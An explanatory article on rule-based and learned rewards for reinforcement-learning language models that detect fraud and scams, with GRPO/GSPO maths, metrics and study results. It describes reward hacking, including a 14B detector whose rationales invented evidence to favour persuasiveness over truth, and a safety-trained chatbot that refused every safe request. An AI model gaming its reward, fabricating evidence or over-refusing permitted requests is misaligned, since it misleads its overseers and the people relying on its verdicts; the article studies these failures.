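# Rule-based and learned rewards for training language models to detect fraud and scams

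## What does a reward do when a language model is trained to detect fraud?

Fraud detection means deciding whether a particular payment, phone call or message is part of an attempt to take money by deception. Banks and payment companies have long done this with hand-written rules and statistical classifiers that turn a transaction's numbers into a risk score. More recently, researchers have tried large language models, which can also read information that is hard to put into numbers, such as names, addresses, product descriptions and what a caller says.

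A language model can be trained to detect fraud with reinforcement learning. The model being trained, or detector, works through past cases with recorded outcomes. A scoring procedure gives each answer a number, called the reward, and training makes answers with high rewards more likely. The reward may come from a rule written by a person or from a second model fitted to data. Either way, training does not reward the detector for good qualities that the scoring procedure leaves out.

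### What the detector reads and writes

In *Reinforcement Learning of Large Language Models for Interpretable Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained three sizes of Qwen3, an open language model, on orders from a Chinese payment company. The detector receives one order as text: the amount, the goods, the shipping address, facts about the card and the internet address, the age of the email account, and earlier orders that share any of these. It writes a rationale listing signs of risk and trust, and a one-word verdict, True (risky) or False. In one rationale, the largest model pointed to three cancelled orders from the same email address, each for 48 US dollars at the same merchant with the same card, followed by a new order with a different card. The model gave the verdict True and named card testing, in which a thief tries stolen cards on small purchases to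 find out which still work.

*SAFE-QAQ* (2026) describes a fraud detector that analyzes the audio of a phone call, so it can use tone of voice as evidence along with the words. A version for live calls can postpone its decision while the evidence is insufficient, but must decide by the last turn.

A detector can also gather evidence. Sharma (2026), in *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, passed a conventional classifier's uncertain cases to a language model with four tools, which return the transaction's details, the classifier's score and the reasons for it, the accounts connected to the payment, and similar labelled cases. After the verdict, an escalation policy either closes the case or sends it to a human reviewer. Such investigations can take many calls. *AMLBench* (2026), a benchmark on cryptocurrency money laundering, lists 19 calls for one case and 354 for another.

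A model can give a coherent rationale for a wrong verdict. On a balanced sample, Sharma's agent was right in 65.0% of cases, while a plain threshold on the classifier's score was right in 71.7%. When the agent disagreed with the threshold, it usually replaced a correct decision with an error, and it gave a coherent rationale for each error. There is even less evidence from live use. Gabani's *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026) surveyed 18 sources on fraud and investigation and found none with clean figures for the time or dollar cost of a single decision.

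"Payment fraud" covers two different crimes. In unauthorised fraud, someone other than the account holder makes the payment, typically with a stolen card number or a hijacked account. In a scam, a liar persuades the account holder to make it. Unauthorised fraud tends to leave traces in the payment record, such as an unfamiliar device or a shipping address far from the cardholder's home. A scam payment comes from the account holder on their usual phone, so most of the evidence is in the conversation before it. *SAFE-QAQ* works through the example of a caller who offers a refund for a lost parcel, in a calm voice that does not fit the urgency of the request.

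The distinction also affects the label, the recorded outcome that training uses as the correct answer. *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of eBay payments, uses unauthorised chargebacks as its label. These are payments reversed after a cardholder disputes them as not their own. A customer who willingly paid a con artist may never appear among those labels.

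### Copying examples or scoring attempts

A language model first learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a huge body of text. Training after that stage is called post-training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gives the model finished examples, here a case together with the rationale and verdict an expert would write, and raises the probability of every token in them. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, and the reward determines whether their tokens become more or less likely. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes both methods with one formula, in which a coefficient multiplies each token's contribution to the training update. The coefficient is always 1 in SFT, but in RL it depends on the reward and can be negative.

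Lin and colleagues chose RL largely because SFT would have required expert explanations that did not exist. Experts would have had to explain thousands of transactions by hand, which would have been very expensive, and their explanations might have disagreed or repeated only the patterns they already knew. RL needed only the order and the bank's label. Lin and colleagues also argue that RL copes better than SFT with new kinds of fraud, which is plausible, but they did not train an SFT model for comparison.

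*SAFE-QAQ* compares supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL). In detecting whether a call was fraudulent, the original audio model had an F1 score of 58.5 out of 100 (F1 combines the share of fraud caught with the share of alarms that were right). SFT raised the score to 84.8, and adding RL after SFT raised it to 90.2. RL without SFT reached 85.7, so either method alone produced most of the gain. But the benchmark also tested whether the model could identify the topic of the call and the type of fraud, and averaged over all three tasks, RL alone scored lower (80.7) than SFT alone (83.0). The two methods therefore seem complementary, though these results come from a single data set.

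### One step of GRPO

*DeepSeekMath* introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that *SAFE-QAQ* uses. An older method, PPO, trains a second large model to estimate how much reward to expect on each case. GRPO drops that model and instead compares the rewards for several attempts at the same case.

Take an order that the bank has labelled fraudulent. The detector produces eight rollouts, each a complete response with its own rationale and verdict. Five end in "fraud" and three in "legitimate". Suppose the reward is an accuracy reward, which pays 1 when the verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise. GRPO then computes an advantage for each rollout $i$ in the group of $G$:

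$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The mean reward is 5/8 = 0.625 and the standard deviation is √(0.625 × 0.375) ≈ 0.484. Each correct rollout gets (1 − 0.625)/0.484 ≈ +0.77, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.625)/0.484 ≈ −1.29. (These figures divide by eight inside the standard deviation. Software that divides by seven gives +0.72 and −1.21, a dependence on convention that *OR Else* (2026) points out.)

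The update comes next. Every token in a rollout carries that rollout's advantage, so all the words of a correct response become somewhat more likely, including any false statement in its rationale. For each token, let $w$ be its probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that sampled it. Training maximises

$$\min\big(w A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(w,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

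averaged over tokens and rollouts. The clip is a brake. With ε = 0.2, the value in *SAFE-QAQ*, a token in a correct rollout gets no further push once its probability has risen by 20%, and a token in a wrong one gets none once its probability has fallen by 20%. A separate penalty, the KL term, discourages the detector from drifting far from a reference copy of itself. When the *SAFE-QAQ* team tried leaving it out, training became unstable and collapsed. The detector then moves on to other cases and the cycle repeats.

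Only reward differences within a group affect the advantages, so a bonus that every rollout receives cancels out. Lin and colleagues gave a format reward for putting the rationale and verdict between the right tags, and found that the model received it almost every time. They weighted accuracy 2.5 times as heavily as format, but this weight also has no effect when all eight rollouts in a group have the right format. It multiplies the gaps between rewards and their standard deviation by the same factor, so the advantages are still +0.77 and −1.29.

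If all eight rollouts receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the detector learns nothing from the case. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) *RePO* (2025) describes this limitation, which affects cases that the detector always gets right or always gets wrong.

Dividing by the standard deviation also gives some cases more weight than others. When seven of eight rollouts are correct, the single wrong rollout gets −2.65, about twice the penalty in the example above. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias towards questions with little variation in correctness. It notes a proposal to remove the division, though this would give less weight to hard questions that the model rarely gets right. For a fraud detector, the choice affects the relative weight of missed fraud and false alarms.

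Lin and colleagues used a variant of GRPO called GSPO, from *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025). GSPO computes the advantage as GRPO does, but replaces the separate ratio $w$ for each token with one length-adjusted ratio for the whole response, and clips whole responses. Its designers argue that when the reward is for a whole response, the correction should also apply to the whole response, and that GRPO's token-by-token ratios add noise that builds up over long responses.

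### Measuring a detector when fraud is rare

The test set of Lin and colleagues holds 5,000 orders, 480 of them fraudulent, which makes a base rate of 9.6%. The rates they report for their trained 8-billion-parameter model correspond, after rounding to whole orders, to this table:

| | Verdict: fraud | Verdict: legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label: fraud | 204 | 276 | 480 |
| Label: legitimate | 451 | 4,069 | 4,520 |
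| Total | 655 | 4,345 | 5,000 |

*Recall* is the share of fraud that the detector catches, here 204/480 = 42.5%. *Precision* is the share of its alarms that are right, here 204/655 ≈ 31%. The *false positive rate* is the share of honest orders it flags, here 451/4,520 ≈ 10%. *F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R), here 0.36. It is low if either precision or recall is low.

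Precision depends heavily on the base rate. When most customers are honest, even a false positive rate of 10% produces many false alarms. In PaySim, the simulated mobile-money data that Sharma used, only 0.129% of transactions are fraudulent. On that data, a detector with the recall and false positive rate shown in the table would raise roughly 180 alarms for each fraud it caught.

Many detectors return a graded score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which a payment counts as fraud. A lower threshold catches more fraud but usually raises more false alarms. To compare detectors by *precision at fixed recall*, evaluators lower each detector's threshold until recall reaches a target, say 80%, and measure its precision there. Qu and colleagues do this with each payment weighted by its dollar value. (Their detector is a small neural network; the language model in their study writes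 the reward.) At 80% recall, the existing eBay model had a precision of 47.1% and the new detector 55.2%. Such figures are comparable only within the same batch of payments, since the existing model's precision at that recall was 61.3% in April and 19.3% in May. A detector that answers only True or False has a single operating point, so measuring its precision at a chosen recall would require a score from it, such as the probability it assigns to the word True.

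### Reward hacking

The definitions above don't include accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, because a program can have high accuracy without catching any fraud. The detector in the table is right on 85.5% of orders, while a program that answered "legitimate" to every order would be right on 90.4%.

An accuracy reward is based on exactly that quantity, so on cases in those proportions the useless program would receive more reward than the trained detector. This is the simplest case of *reward hacking*, which means raising the measured reward without doing the intended task better. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem as a gap between the true objective, which nobody can compute, and a proxy used in its place. According to the paper, hacking happens when training shifts the model towards outputs that score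 well on the proxy but do worse on the true objective. The paper connects this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A reward that a program can check mechanically can also be hacked, because the program checks only the final answer and not how the model reached it.

Lin and colleagues balanced their training set, with 2,586 legitimate orders and 2,314 fraudulent ones, to discourage the detector from always answering "legitimate". Such a detector would earn only about 53% of the accuracy reward. This precaution matters even more with GRPO or GSPO, because a detector that has collapsed into one answer gives the same verdict all eight times on every case. The accuracy reward is then the same across each group, so the advantages are zero and this reward can no longer correct the detector, even on the fraud it keeps missing.

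### A reward rule is not a fraud rule

A rule-based reward can be confused with a rule-based fraud engine, the older kind of system that blocks a payment when, for example, the amount exceeds a set limit. An engine applies rules that define what fraud looks like to live payments. PaySim includes one such rule, which flags 16 of 6.4 million transactions, although 8,213 are fraudulent.

A rule-based reward scores the detector during training and plays no part in live decisions. The rule can be as simple as "give 1 if the verdict matches the label" and need not contain anything about fraud. The usual criticism of rule engines is that criminals work out the fixed thresholds and stay under them. That criticism does not apply to a rule-based reward, because criminals face only the detector it helped train.

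An engine can still affect the reward through the payments it blocks. Qu and colleagues' training set contains about 2.06 million approved payments and 3.91 million that older models and rules had blocked. A blocked payment never goes through, so it can't lead to a chargeback that would give an accuracy reward a label to check the verdict against.

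## What makes a reward rule-based or learned?

Rewards called "rule-based" can be very different. Lin and colleagues use the term for their accuracy and format rewards, which a program can compute in a few lines of code. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) use it for a system built at OpenAI to teach a chatbot which requests to refuse. A language model grades each response against a list of written statements, and a formula with fitted weights combines the grades.

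"Rule-based" and "learned" can describe different parts of the same reward, which causes confusion. It helps to ask separately who wrote the criterion, what applies it to a response, and what data shaped it.

### Six designs

| Design | Who wrote the criterion? | What applies it to a response? | What data shaped it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy reward | A person | A program that compares verdict and label | None |
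| Format or length rule | A person | A program | None |
| Reward code | A person or a language model | A program | None, unless someone tests many versions on labelled cases and keeps the best |
| Rubric with a judge | Often a language model, sometimes a person | A judge | The judge's own training data and, for some rubrics, reference answers or preference data |
| Preference-trained reward model | Nobody | The fitted model | Pairs of responses, with a choice between them |
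| Fraud classifier's score | Nobody, apart from a short rule that turns the score into a reward | The classifier and the short rule | Past cases with labels |

An accuracy reward doesn't use a fitted model, but it needs a label for every case, and any error in a label makes the reward wrong too. Format and length rules don't need labels. A length rule, for example, might subtract a little for each word over a limit, whether or not the case is fraud.

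The general form of these designs is reward code, a function that takes the verdict, the label and any other inputs its author chooses, such as the value of the payment. *LLM-Enhanced Self-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Step E-Commerce Payment Fraud Risk Detection* (2025), an eBay study, uses a language model to write such a function. Qu and colleagues ran 40 rounds of ten candidate functions each and kept the one that did best on labelled payments. I would count that selection as a form of fitting, even though the result is readable code.

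A classifier's score can replace a missing label. If the classifier gives a case a probability *p* of being fraud, the reward might be *p* for the verdict "fraud" and 1 − *p* for "legitimate". The detector then learns to match the classifier's verdicts, including the wrong ones. Qu and colleagues use a classifier's score in a similar way for blocked payments, inside code that their language model wrote, so their reward belongs in two rows of the table.

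The names that papers give their rewards can hide such mixtures. You, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Traceable LLM Reasoning for Fake-Order Fraud Detection*, trained a detector at ByteDance to spot orders that merchants or influencers fake to inflate their figures. Their "accuracy reward" is

$$r = 0.9\,m\,h + 0.1\,s$$

Here $m$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The detector also outputs a confidence level, and $h$ is 1 for high, 2/3 for medium and 1/3 for low. The last term, $s$, is the similarity between the rationale and a reference rationale, measured with a Sentence-BERT encoder, a neural network that turns text into a list of numbers. Part of this "accuracy" reward therefore comes from a learned model that compares rationales and does not use the verdict. A language model, DeepSeek-R1, also produced many of the reference rationales by expanding analysts' brief notes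 or writing an explanation to fit the label.

The written part of the formula has its own weakness, since the detector can maximise this reward by claiming high confidence every time. High confidence earns the most reward when the answer is right, and it makes no difference when the answer is wrong because $m$ is then 0.

You et al. add a separate "reasoning reward", which measures how much the rationale raises the detector's own probability of writing the correct answer. The model being trained therefore helps determine its own reward. To make this harder to exploit, they also check what share of the keywords listed for the correct answer appear in the rationale.

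### The weighted rubric score

A rubric divides the judgement of a response into separate criteria. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, compute the reward as

$$R(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

where $x$ is the case, $y$ is the response, $k$ is the number of criteria and $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$. The value $c_j(x,y)$ is 1 if the judge finds that the response meets criterion $j$, and 0 otherwise. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met, so it lies between 0 and 1.

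Gunjal and colleagues give essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Pitfall criteria get 0.9 and are worded positively, as in "the response avoids misinformation", so a response earns the points by avoiding the fault. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) allow negative weights instead. A response without the fault earns the absolute value of the weight, and the score's denominator is the sum of the weights' absolute values.

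Gunjal and colleagues also tried having the judge use the whole rubric to give a single score from 1 to 10. The rubric's writer then doesn't have to choose exact weights, but how much each criterion counts depends on the judge and can't be read from the formula.

An accuracy reward is a rubric reward with one criterion, "the verdict matches the label", and a weight of 1. A program can find its $c_j$ by comparing two words, but only a person or a capable model can decide whether a rationale "identifies the request to move money to a new account". A judge model learned to do this in training, and nobody wrote down the procedure it follows. A rubric reward that needs such a judge therefore combines written criteria with a learned way of applying them, and either can fail.

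Mahmoud and colleagues separated these failures on medical and science questions. To measure errors of application, they compared several judges with the majority vote of three stronger models, using the same responses and criteria. In 10.3% of its judgements on the medical questions, GPT-4o-mini credited a criterion that the panel rejected, and in 6.8% it withheld credit that the panel gave. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a smaller open model, gave credit that the panel rejected in 37.1% of its judgements. Even GPT-5 disagreed with the panel 7.4% of the time, though the panel can also be wrong.

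They then looked for faults in the rubric by asking strong judges to compare a model before and after training. The judges preferred the trained model when they used the rubric, but preferred the original when asked about overall quality without it. The trained model's responses were more complete but less accurate and less concise. The rubric gave too little weight to the qualities that declined, so a better judge would not have solved this problem.

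### A reward model fitted to preferences

To build a preference-trained reward model, annotators look at two responses to the same case and choose the better one. A model then learns to give the chosen response a higher score. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *OpenRubrics*, describe the Bradley-Terry model as the standard basis for this training. It turns the gap between two scores into the probability that an annotator would choose one response over the other. The loss, which training tries to make small, is

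$$\mathcal{L}(\phi)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The symbols are:

- $D$ is the collection of comparisons, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over it.
- $x$ is the case, $y_w$ the response the annotator chose and $y_l$ the one the annotator rejected.
- $r_\phi$ is the reward model's score, and $\phi$ stands for the parameters that training adjusts.
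- $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts a gap $z$ into a probability between 0 and 1, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm.

If the chosen response scores 2 points higher, the model gives that choice a probability of 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the probability is 0.12 and the loss is 2.13.

The loss depends only on the gap between the scores of responses to the same case. Adding 5 to every score for a case leaves the loss unchanged, so a score of 3 on one case may not mean the same as a 3 on another. This is harmless in GRPO, which compares responses to the same case, but it means the raw score can't be used to measure quality against a fixed pass mark.

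A comparison also records which response the annotator chose, but not why. If fraud analysts choose longer rationales because they contain more evidence, the reward model may learn to favour evidence, length or both, and its parameters don't show which. Gunjal and colleagues note that preference-based reward models tend to pick up on length, formatting and annotators' biases.

### OpenAI's Rule Based Rewards

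Mu and colleagues encountered this loss of information in safety training. They had detailed instructions about when a chatbot should refuse a request and in what tone. Annotators had to turn those instructions into rankings, and a reward model had to recover them from the rankings. In one experiment, some annotators favoured replies about self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which would not have helped people outside the US.

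A second, more serious problem was that the first chatbot they trained on human safety rankings refused every safe request in the evaluation. Only a third of the safe requests in the ranking data came with an example of a bad refusal, so the reward model scored unnecessary refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. A reward model for fraud could develop the same fault if few of its comparisons showed an analyst rejecting a false alarm.

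Their alternative keeps the instructions inside the reward. They wrote yes-or-no propositions, such as "the response contains a short apology" and "the response contains judgmental language", along with rules about which combinations are ideal, acceptable or unacceptable. A grader, which is a judge in the terms used here, estimates the probability that each proposition is true. The total reward is

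$$R_{\text{total}}(x,y)=R_{\text{pref}}(x,y)+\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,f_i(x,y)$$

where $R_{\text{pref}}$ is the score of a reward model trained on preferences about helpfulness, each $f_i$ is a number computed from the grader's probabilities, $w_i$ is its weight, and $N$ is between 18 and 23, depending on the type of reply required.

To fit the weights, Mu and colleagues generated four responses of differing quality for each of about 6,700 requests. The written rules put these responses in order. For any better response $y_a$ and worse response $y_b$, the fitting procedure minimises

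$$\max\big(0,\;1-[R_{\text{total}}(x,y_a)-R_{\text{total}}(x,y_b)]\big)$$

This is a hinge loss, which falls to zero once the better response scores at least 1 point higher than the worse one. Fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop because there are so few weights. Weights set by hand generally produced more unnecessary refusals than fitted weights.

People write the propositions and the ordering rules, while the grader, the weights and the helpfulness model are learned. The choice of grader matters a great deal. On hand-labelled responses, the largest grader classified 93.6% of propositions correctly and the smallest 43.8%, which is below the 50% expected from a coin toss.

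In the human evaluation, the chatbot trained with this reward avoided disallowed content 97.3% of the time and avoided unnecessary refusals 97.0% of the time. The version trained on human safety rankings, after the researchers had corrected the imbalance, scored 100% and 84.7% on the same measures. The evaluators did not know which model had written each reply, but they were members of the research team and judged replies to only 353 requests. The result is still good evidence that written propositions can be used to train a model on a detailed policy with little human labelling. Mu and colleagues expected the method to be harder to apply to subjective tasks such as judging an essay.

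### Training models to write rubrics

Mu and colleagues wrote one set of propositions for each type of reply. Gunjal and colleagues had a language model use a reference answer to write a separate rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each question. Their best version outperformed a judge that scored responses without a rubric. For a fraud case, an experienced analyst's notes might serve as the reference answer.

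*OpenRubrics* derives its rubrics from preferences instead. A language model receives a prompt with a preferred and a rejected response and writes criteria that could explain the choice. Some are hard rules, which restate explicit requirements in the prompt, and others are principles, such as sound reasoning. The same model then applies the rubric to the responses, and Liu and colleagues discard the rubric if the result does not match the recorded preference. They train a rubric writer and a judge on the remaining rubrics. On benchmarks that mostly involve choosing the better of two responses, the trained rubric writer and judge together averaged 70.1, compared with 57.7 for the same base model without this training.

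Passing the filter is limited evidence that a rubric states the reason for the choice. With a single pair of responses, a judge that guessed at random would let half of all rubrics through. A judge might also work out the preference from the responses themselves, without really using the rubric.

*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes Rubric-ARM, a system that trains both a rubric writer and a judge with reinforcement learning. The rubric writer produces criteria for a prompt, and the judge uses them to choose between two responses. The reward is 1 if the choice matches the recorded preference and 0 otherwise. Training alternates between improving the judge with the rubric writer fixed and improving the rubric writer with the judge fixed. The judge also receives a format reward for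 addressing every criterion before it decides.

Rubric-ARM raised the benchmark average from 70.1 to 74.8. Updating the rubric writer before the judge lowered it to 72.4, and removing the format reward lowered it to 72.6. To use the system as a reward, Xu and colleagues have the judge compare each rollout with a baseline response twice, swapping the order because judges can favour whichever response comes first. The rollout earns 0.5 for each comparison it wins.

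These rubrics are readable, but preference data determines what they contain. Rubric-ARM rewards a criterion that helps the judge predict which response was preferred, whether or not a fraud expert would endorse that criterion. If the annotators favoured confident language, a criterion that rewarded it would also help the judge. The advantage over a plain preference-trained model is that a person can read and remove such a criterion. These papers test neither system on fraud; they cover instruction following, general helpfulness, writing and medical questions.

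### One message under four rewards

Suppose a bank customer receives this invented text message:

> This is the security team at Northgate Bank. Someone has tried to take £940 from your account. Move your savings today to the new safe account we have opened for you. Do not tell branch staff, as they are under investigation.

The customer sends the money and later reports a scam, so the label is "fraud". The detector produces two responses.

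**Response A** gives the verdict "fraud". Its rationale is that the sender wants the customer's money and that the message contains spelling mistakes and a link to a fake website. The message has no spelling mistakes and no link.

**Response B** gives the verdict "legitimate". Its rationale correctly notes that the sender asks the customer to move savings to a new account and to hide this from branch staff. It then concludes that the alert is probably genuine because the sender names the bank and a specific attempted payment.

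The rubric has four criteria: the verdict matches the label (weight 4), the rationale identifies the request to move money to a new account (3), it makes no unsupported factual claims about the message (2), and it mentions the request for secrecy (1). Response A meets only the verdict criterion and gets 4/10, while Response B meets the other three and gets 6/10.

The remaining scores, and the models that produce them, are hypothetical. A preference-trained reward model, trained on the choices of analysts who usually preferred the fuller explanation, gives A −0.5 and B 1.0. A classifier trained on stolen-card payments takes only the payment record as input. Because the customer paid from their usual phone, it estimates the probability of fraud at 0.2.

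| Reward | Response A ("fraud") | Response B ("legitimate") | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy reward | 1 | 0 | A |
| Rubric with an accurate judge | 0.4 | 0.6 | B |
| Preference-trained reward model | −0.5 | 1.0 | B |
| Fraud classifier's score | 0.2 | 0.8 | B |

If these were the only two rollouts, GRPO would give the higher-scoring one an advantage of +1 and the other −1, regardless of the gap between their scores. The rubric scores B only slightly above A, but it would push the detector as hard as the accuracy reward, which scores A well above B. The accuracy reward would make both the right verdict and the invented link more likely. The other three rewards would make the detector more likely to call this scam legitimate.

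Those three errors need different repairs. The rubric's author can raise the weight of the verdict above 6, so no rationale can make up for a wrong answer. The preference-trained model needs comparisons in which a well-written rationale loses because its verdict is wrong, and the classifier needs access to the message.

An inaccurate judge could also reverse the rubric's ranking. If the judge counted "the sender wants the customer's money" as identifying the request to move money to a new account, Response A would rise to 0.7 and overtake B. Training would then push the detector towards "fraud", as its operators want, but only because the judge had credited evidence missing from the rationale.

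## How well does rewarding only the correct verdict work?

In the bank-message example, the accuracy reward was the only one of the four that favoured the right verdict, but it also reinforced an invented link. Lin and colleagues trained fraud detectors mainly on such a reward using card orders, and *SAFE-QAQ* did so using phone calls. Verdicts improved in both studies. The effect on the rationales is harder to judge, though it was clearly bad in one model.

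### Card orders

Lin and colleagues trained on 4,900 orders from June to December 2023 and tested on 5,000 from January to June 2024. Splitting by date is the right choice because a live detector is always used on orders later than the ones it learned from. The prompt listed no signs of risk or trust, so the detector had to find useful ones itself.

The table shows results for the three sizes of Qwen3, in billions of parameters (B). The last two rows show results calculated from the test set for programs that give every order the same verdict.

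| Detector | Recall | False positive rate | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, untrained | 37.1% | 33.9% | 0.163 | 63.3% |
| 4B, trained | 43.1% | 10.6% | 0.359 | 85.2% |
| 8B, untrained | 84.4% | 79.4% | 0.181 | 26.8% |
| 8B, trained | 42.5% | 10.0% | 0.360 | 85.5% |
| 14B, untrained | 52.9% | 50.4% | 0.169 | 49.9% |
| 14B, trained | 46.0% | 12.7% | 0.347 | 83.3% |
| Always "legitimate" | 0% | 0% | 0 | 90.4% |
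| Always "fraud" | 100% | 100% | 0.175 | 9.6% |

Most of the gain came from fewer false alarms. The untrained 8B model flagged four in five honest orders. Training cut that to one in ten, but recall also fell by about half. (The paper's results table implies a relative drop of 49.6%. Its text gives 60.5%, which matches a different version of the model.) The 4B model improved on both false alarms and recall.

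The models learned something about which orders were fraudulent, rather than only learning to say "fraud" less often. A detector that flags orders at random flags the same share of fraudulent orders (recall) as of honest ones (false positive rate), so the gap between the two rates is a quick test of whether a model can recognise fraud. The gap was 3, 5 and 3 percentage points for the three model sizes before training, and about 33 points for all three afterwards.

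Lin and colleagues also draw a "less is more" lesson from the 14B model's lower F1, but the evidence for it is weak. That model has the widest gap of the three (33.3 points, against 32.5 for each of the others), and its F1 is lower because it flags more orders. With only one reported result per size, the three models are best treated as equally good at the verdict.

### Two programs that ignore the order

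Always answering "legitimate" beats all three trained models on accuracy, not only the 8B model discussed earlier. The program that always answers "fraud" is more informative. Its recall is 1 and its precision equals the base rate, so its F1 is

$$\frac{2 \times 0.096 \times 1}{0.096 + 1} \approx 0.175$$

The trained models scored 0.35 to 0.36, about twice as high as the untrained models, which scored 0.163 to 0.181. But the untrained models were only about as good as a program that uses no information about the order.

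Four commercial models, GPT-4.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored between 0.146 and 0.162, below the same baseline of 0.175. Lin and colleagues attribute this to a "calibration gap", meaning that general models detect the relevant signals but have not learned how much weight to give them or what threshold to use for flagging an order. A bad threshold can't be the whole explanation, because a model that ranked orders well would still flag a noticeably larger share of fraudulent orders than of honest ones, unless it flagged nearly everything or nearly nothing. The way these models weighed the evidence had almost no relation to the bank's labels. The two shares differ by less than 3 percentage points for the four commercial models, and two large open models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, flagged honest orders slightly more often than fraudulent ones.

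That finding may not apply to current models. The commercial baselines date from 2025, and Lin and colleagues ran them without extended reasoning because it would be too slow for live payments. Reasoning might have improved their results considerably. When the *SAFE-QAQ* team gave call transcripts to two DeepSeek models, the standard model V3 scored 14.6 on fraud detection and the reasoning model R1 scored 79.3, although calls are a different task from card orders.

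Lin and colleagues also did not run a conventional classifier on the same orders, so their results don't show whether a bank would gain anything by switching to a language model. In Sharma's study of PaySim, a plain threshold on such a classifier beat the language-model agent. Nor did Lin and colleagues test supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the verdict alone. They argued against SFT because expert rationales are expensive, but verdict-only SFT needs just the order and the label, which is exactly what their RL used. *Understanding Structured Financial Data with LLMs* (2025) fine-tuned three language models this way, and they did not consistently beat a model that had not been fine-tuned but looked up relevant past cases before answering. No one has yet compared label-only SFT with an accuracy reward on the same fraud data, so much of Lin and colleagues' gain may have come from the labels and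 little of it from RL.

A one-word verdict may itself limit performance. *Understanding Structured Financial Data with LLMs* asked models for a risk score from 1 to 5 instead of a yes or no, and the score gave better F1 in most cases. An accuracy reward, as used here, trains only the yes or no. Training on balanced data also sets a particular trade-off between missed fraud and false alarms, which the next section explains.

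### Expert advice and short answers

Lin and colleagues trained a second version of each model with a different prompt. It listed signals chosen by the company's anti-fraud experts, such as a payment routed through an anonymous network, and it required a brief answer. They call this the compressed setup. The models trained this way wrote 61 to 96 tokens per order, against 283 to 447 in the standard setup, and they learned far less:

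| Size | F1, standard setup | F1, compressed setup | False positive rate, standard | False positive rate, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 0.359 | 0.180 | 10.6% | 27.2% |
| 8B | 0.360 | 0.192 | 10.0% | 22.7% |
| 14B | 0.347 | 0.185 | 12.7% | 23.5% |

All three compressed models score just above the program that always answers "fraud". Lin and colleagues suggest that the experts' list may have stopped the models from exploring other signals, and that the short answers may have left them too little room to reason.

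The experiment changed both the prompt and the answer length, so their effects cannot be separated. Two more runs would separate them, one with the experts' list and free length, and one with the open prompt and short answers. Without those runs, there isn't enough evidence to conclude that expert advice harms training.

The trained 8B model in the same paper tends to state its conclusion in the opening sentence and then justify it, which counts against the reasoning explanation. A language model writes from left to right, so words that come after a conclusion cannot have helped to reach it. Yet this model has the best F1 of the three. If it usually works this way, its long rationales don't help with detection, and shortening them should have done little harm. The experts' list, or something else in the compressed prompt, would then be the more likely cause. Lin and colleagues describe the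 8B model's style from examples and don't report how often it puts the conclusion first, so this evidence is only suggestive.

Even in the standard setup, training made the responses shorter, by 63% for the 4B model and 29% for the other two, although nothing in the reward mentioned length. Lin and colleagues chose GSPO over GRPO partly to avoid growing responses. GRPO divides each response's contribution by its length, so a long wrong answer receives a weaker penalty per token than a short one. But GSPO has the same division in another place. Its ratio for a response $y$ to a case $x$ is

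$$s = \exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})}\Big)$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens, $\pi_\theta$ is the model being updated and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the copy that wrote the response. Differentiating gives

$$\nabla_\theta s = \frac{s}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})$$

so the push on each token is still divided by the length of the response. The change of algorithm therefore does not explain the shorter responses. Rationales also shrank in *SAFE-QAQ*, which used GRPO, and in content-moderation work at Meta discussed later with rubrics. A simpler guess is that a reward which pays only for the verdict gives a model no reason to keep the other words. Lin and colleagues call the result "information density", but they did not measure how much of the useful evidence survived.

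### Why did the 14B model invent evidence?

Lin and colleagues also tested whether the rationales matched the facts of the order. A much larger Qwen3 model acted as judge and failed any rationale that contained even a minor factual error or unsupported claim. The 4B and 8B models passed more than 80% of the time both before and after training, but the 14B model's pass rate fell by 46.7 percentage points.

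They interpret this as reward hacking. In their view, the largest model is fluent enough to fabricate convincing evidence, and it favours persuasiveness over truth to maximise the reward.

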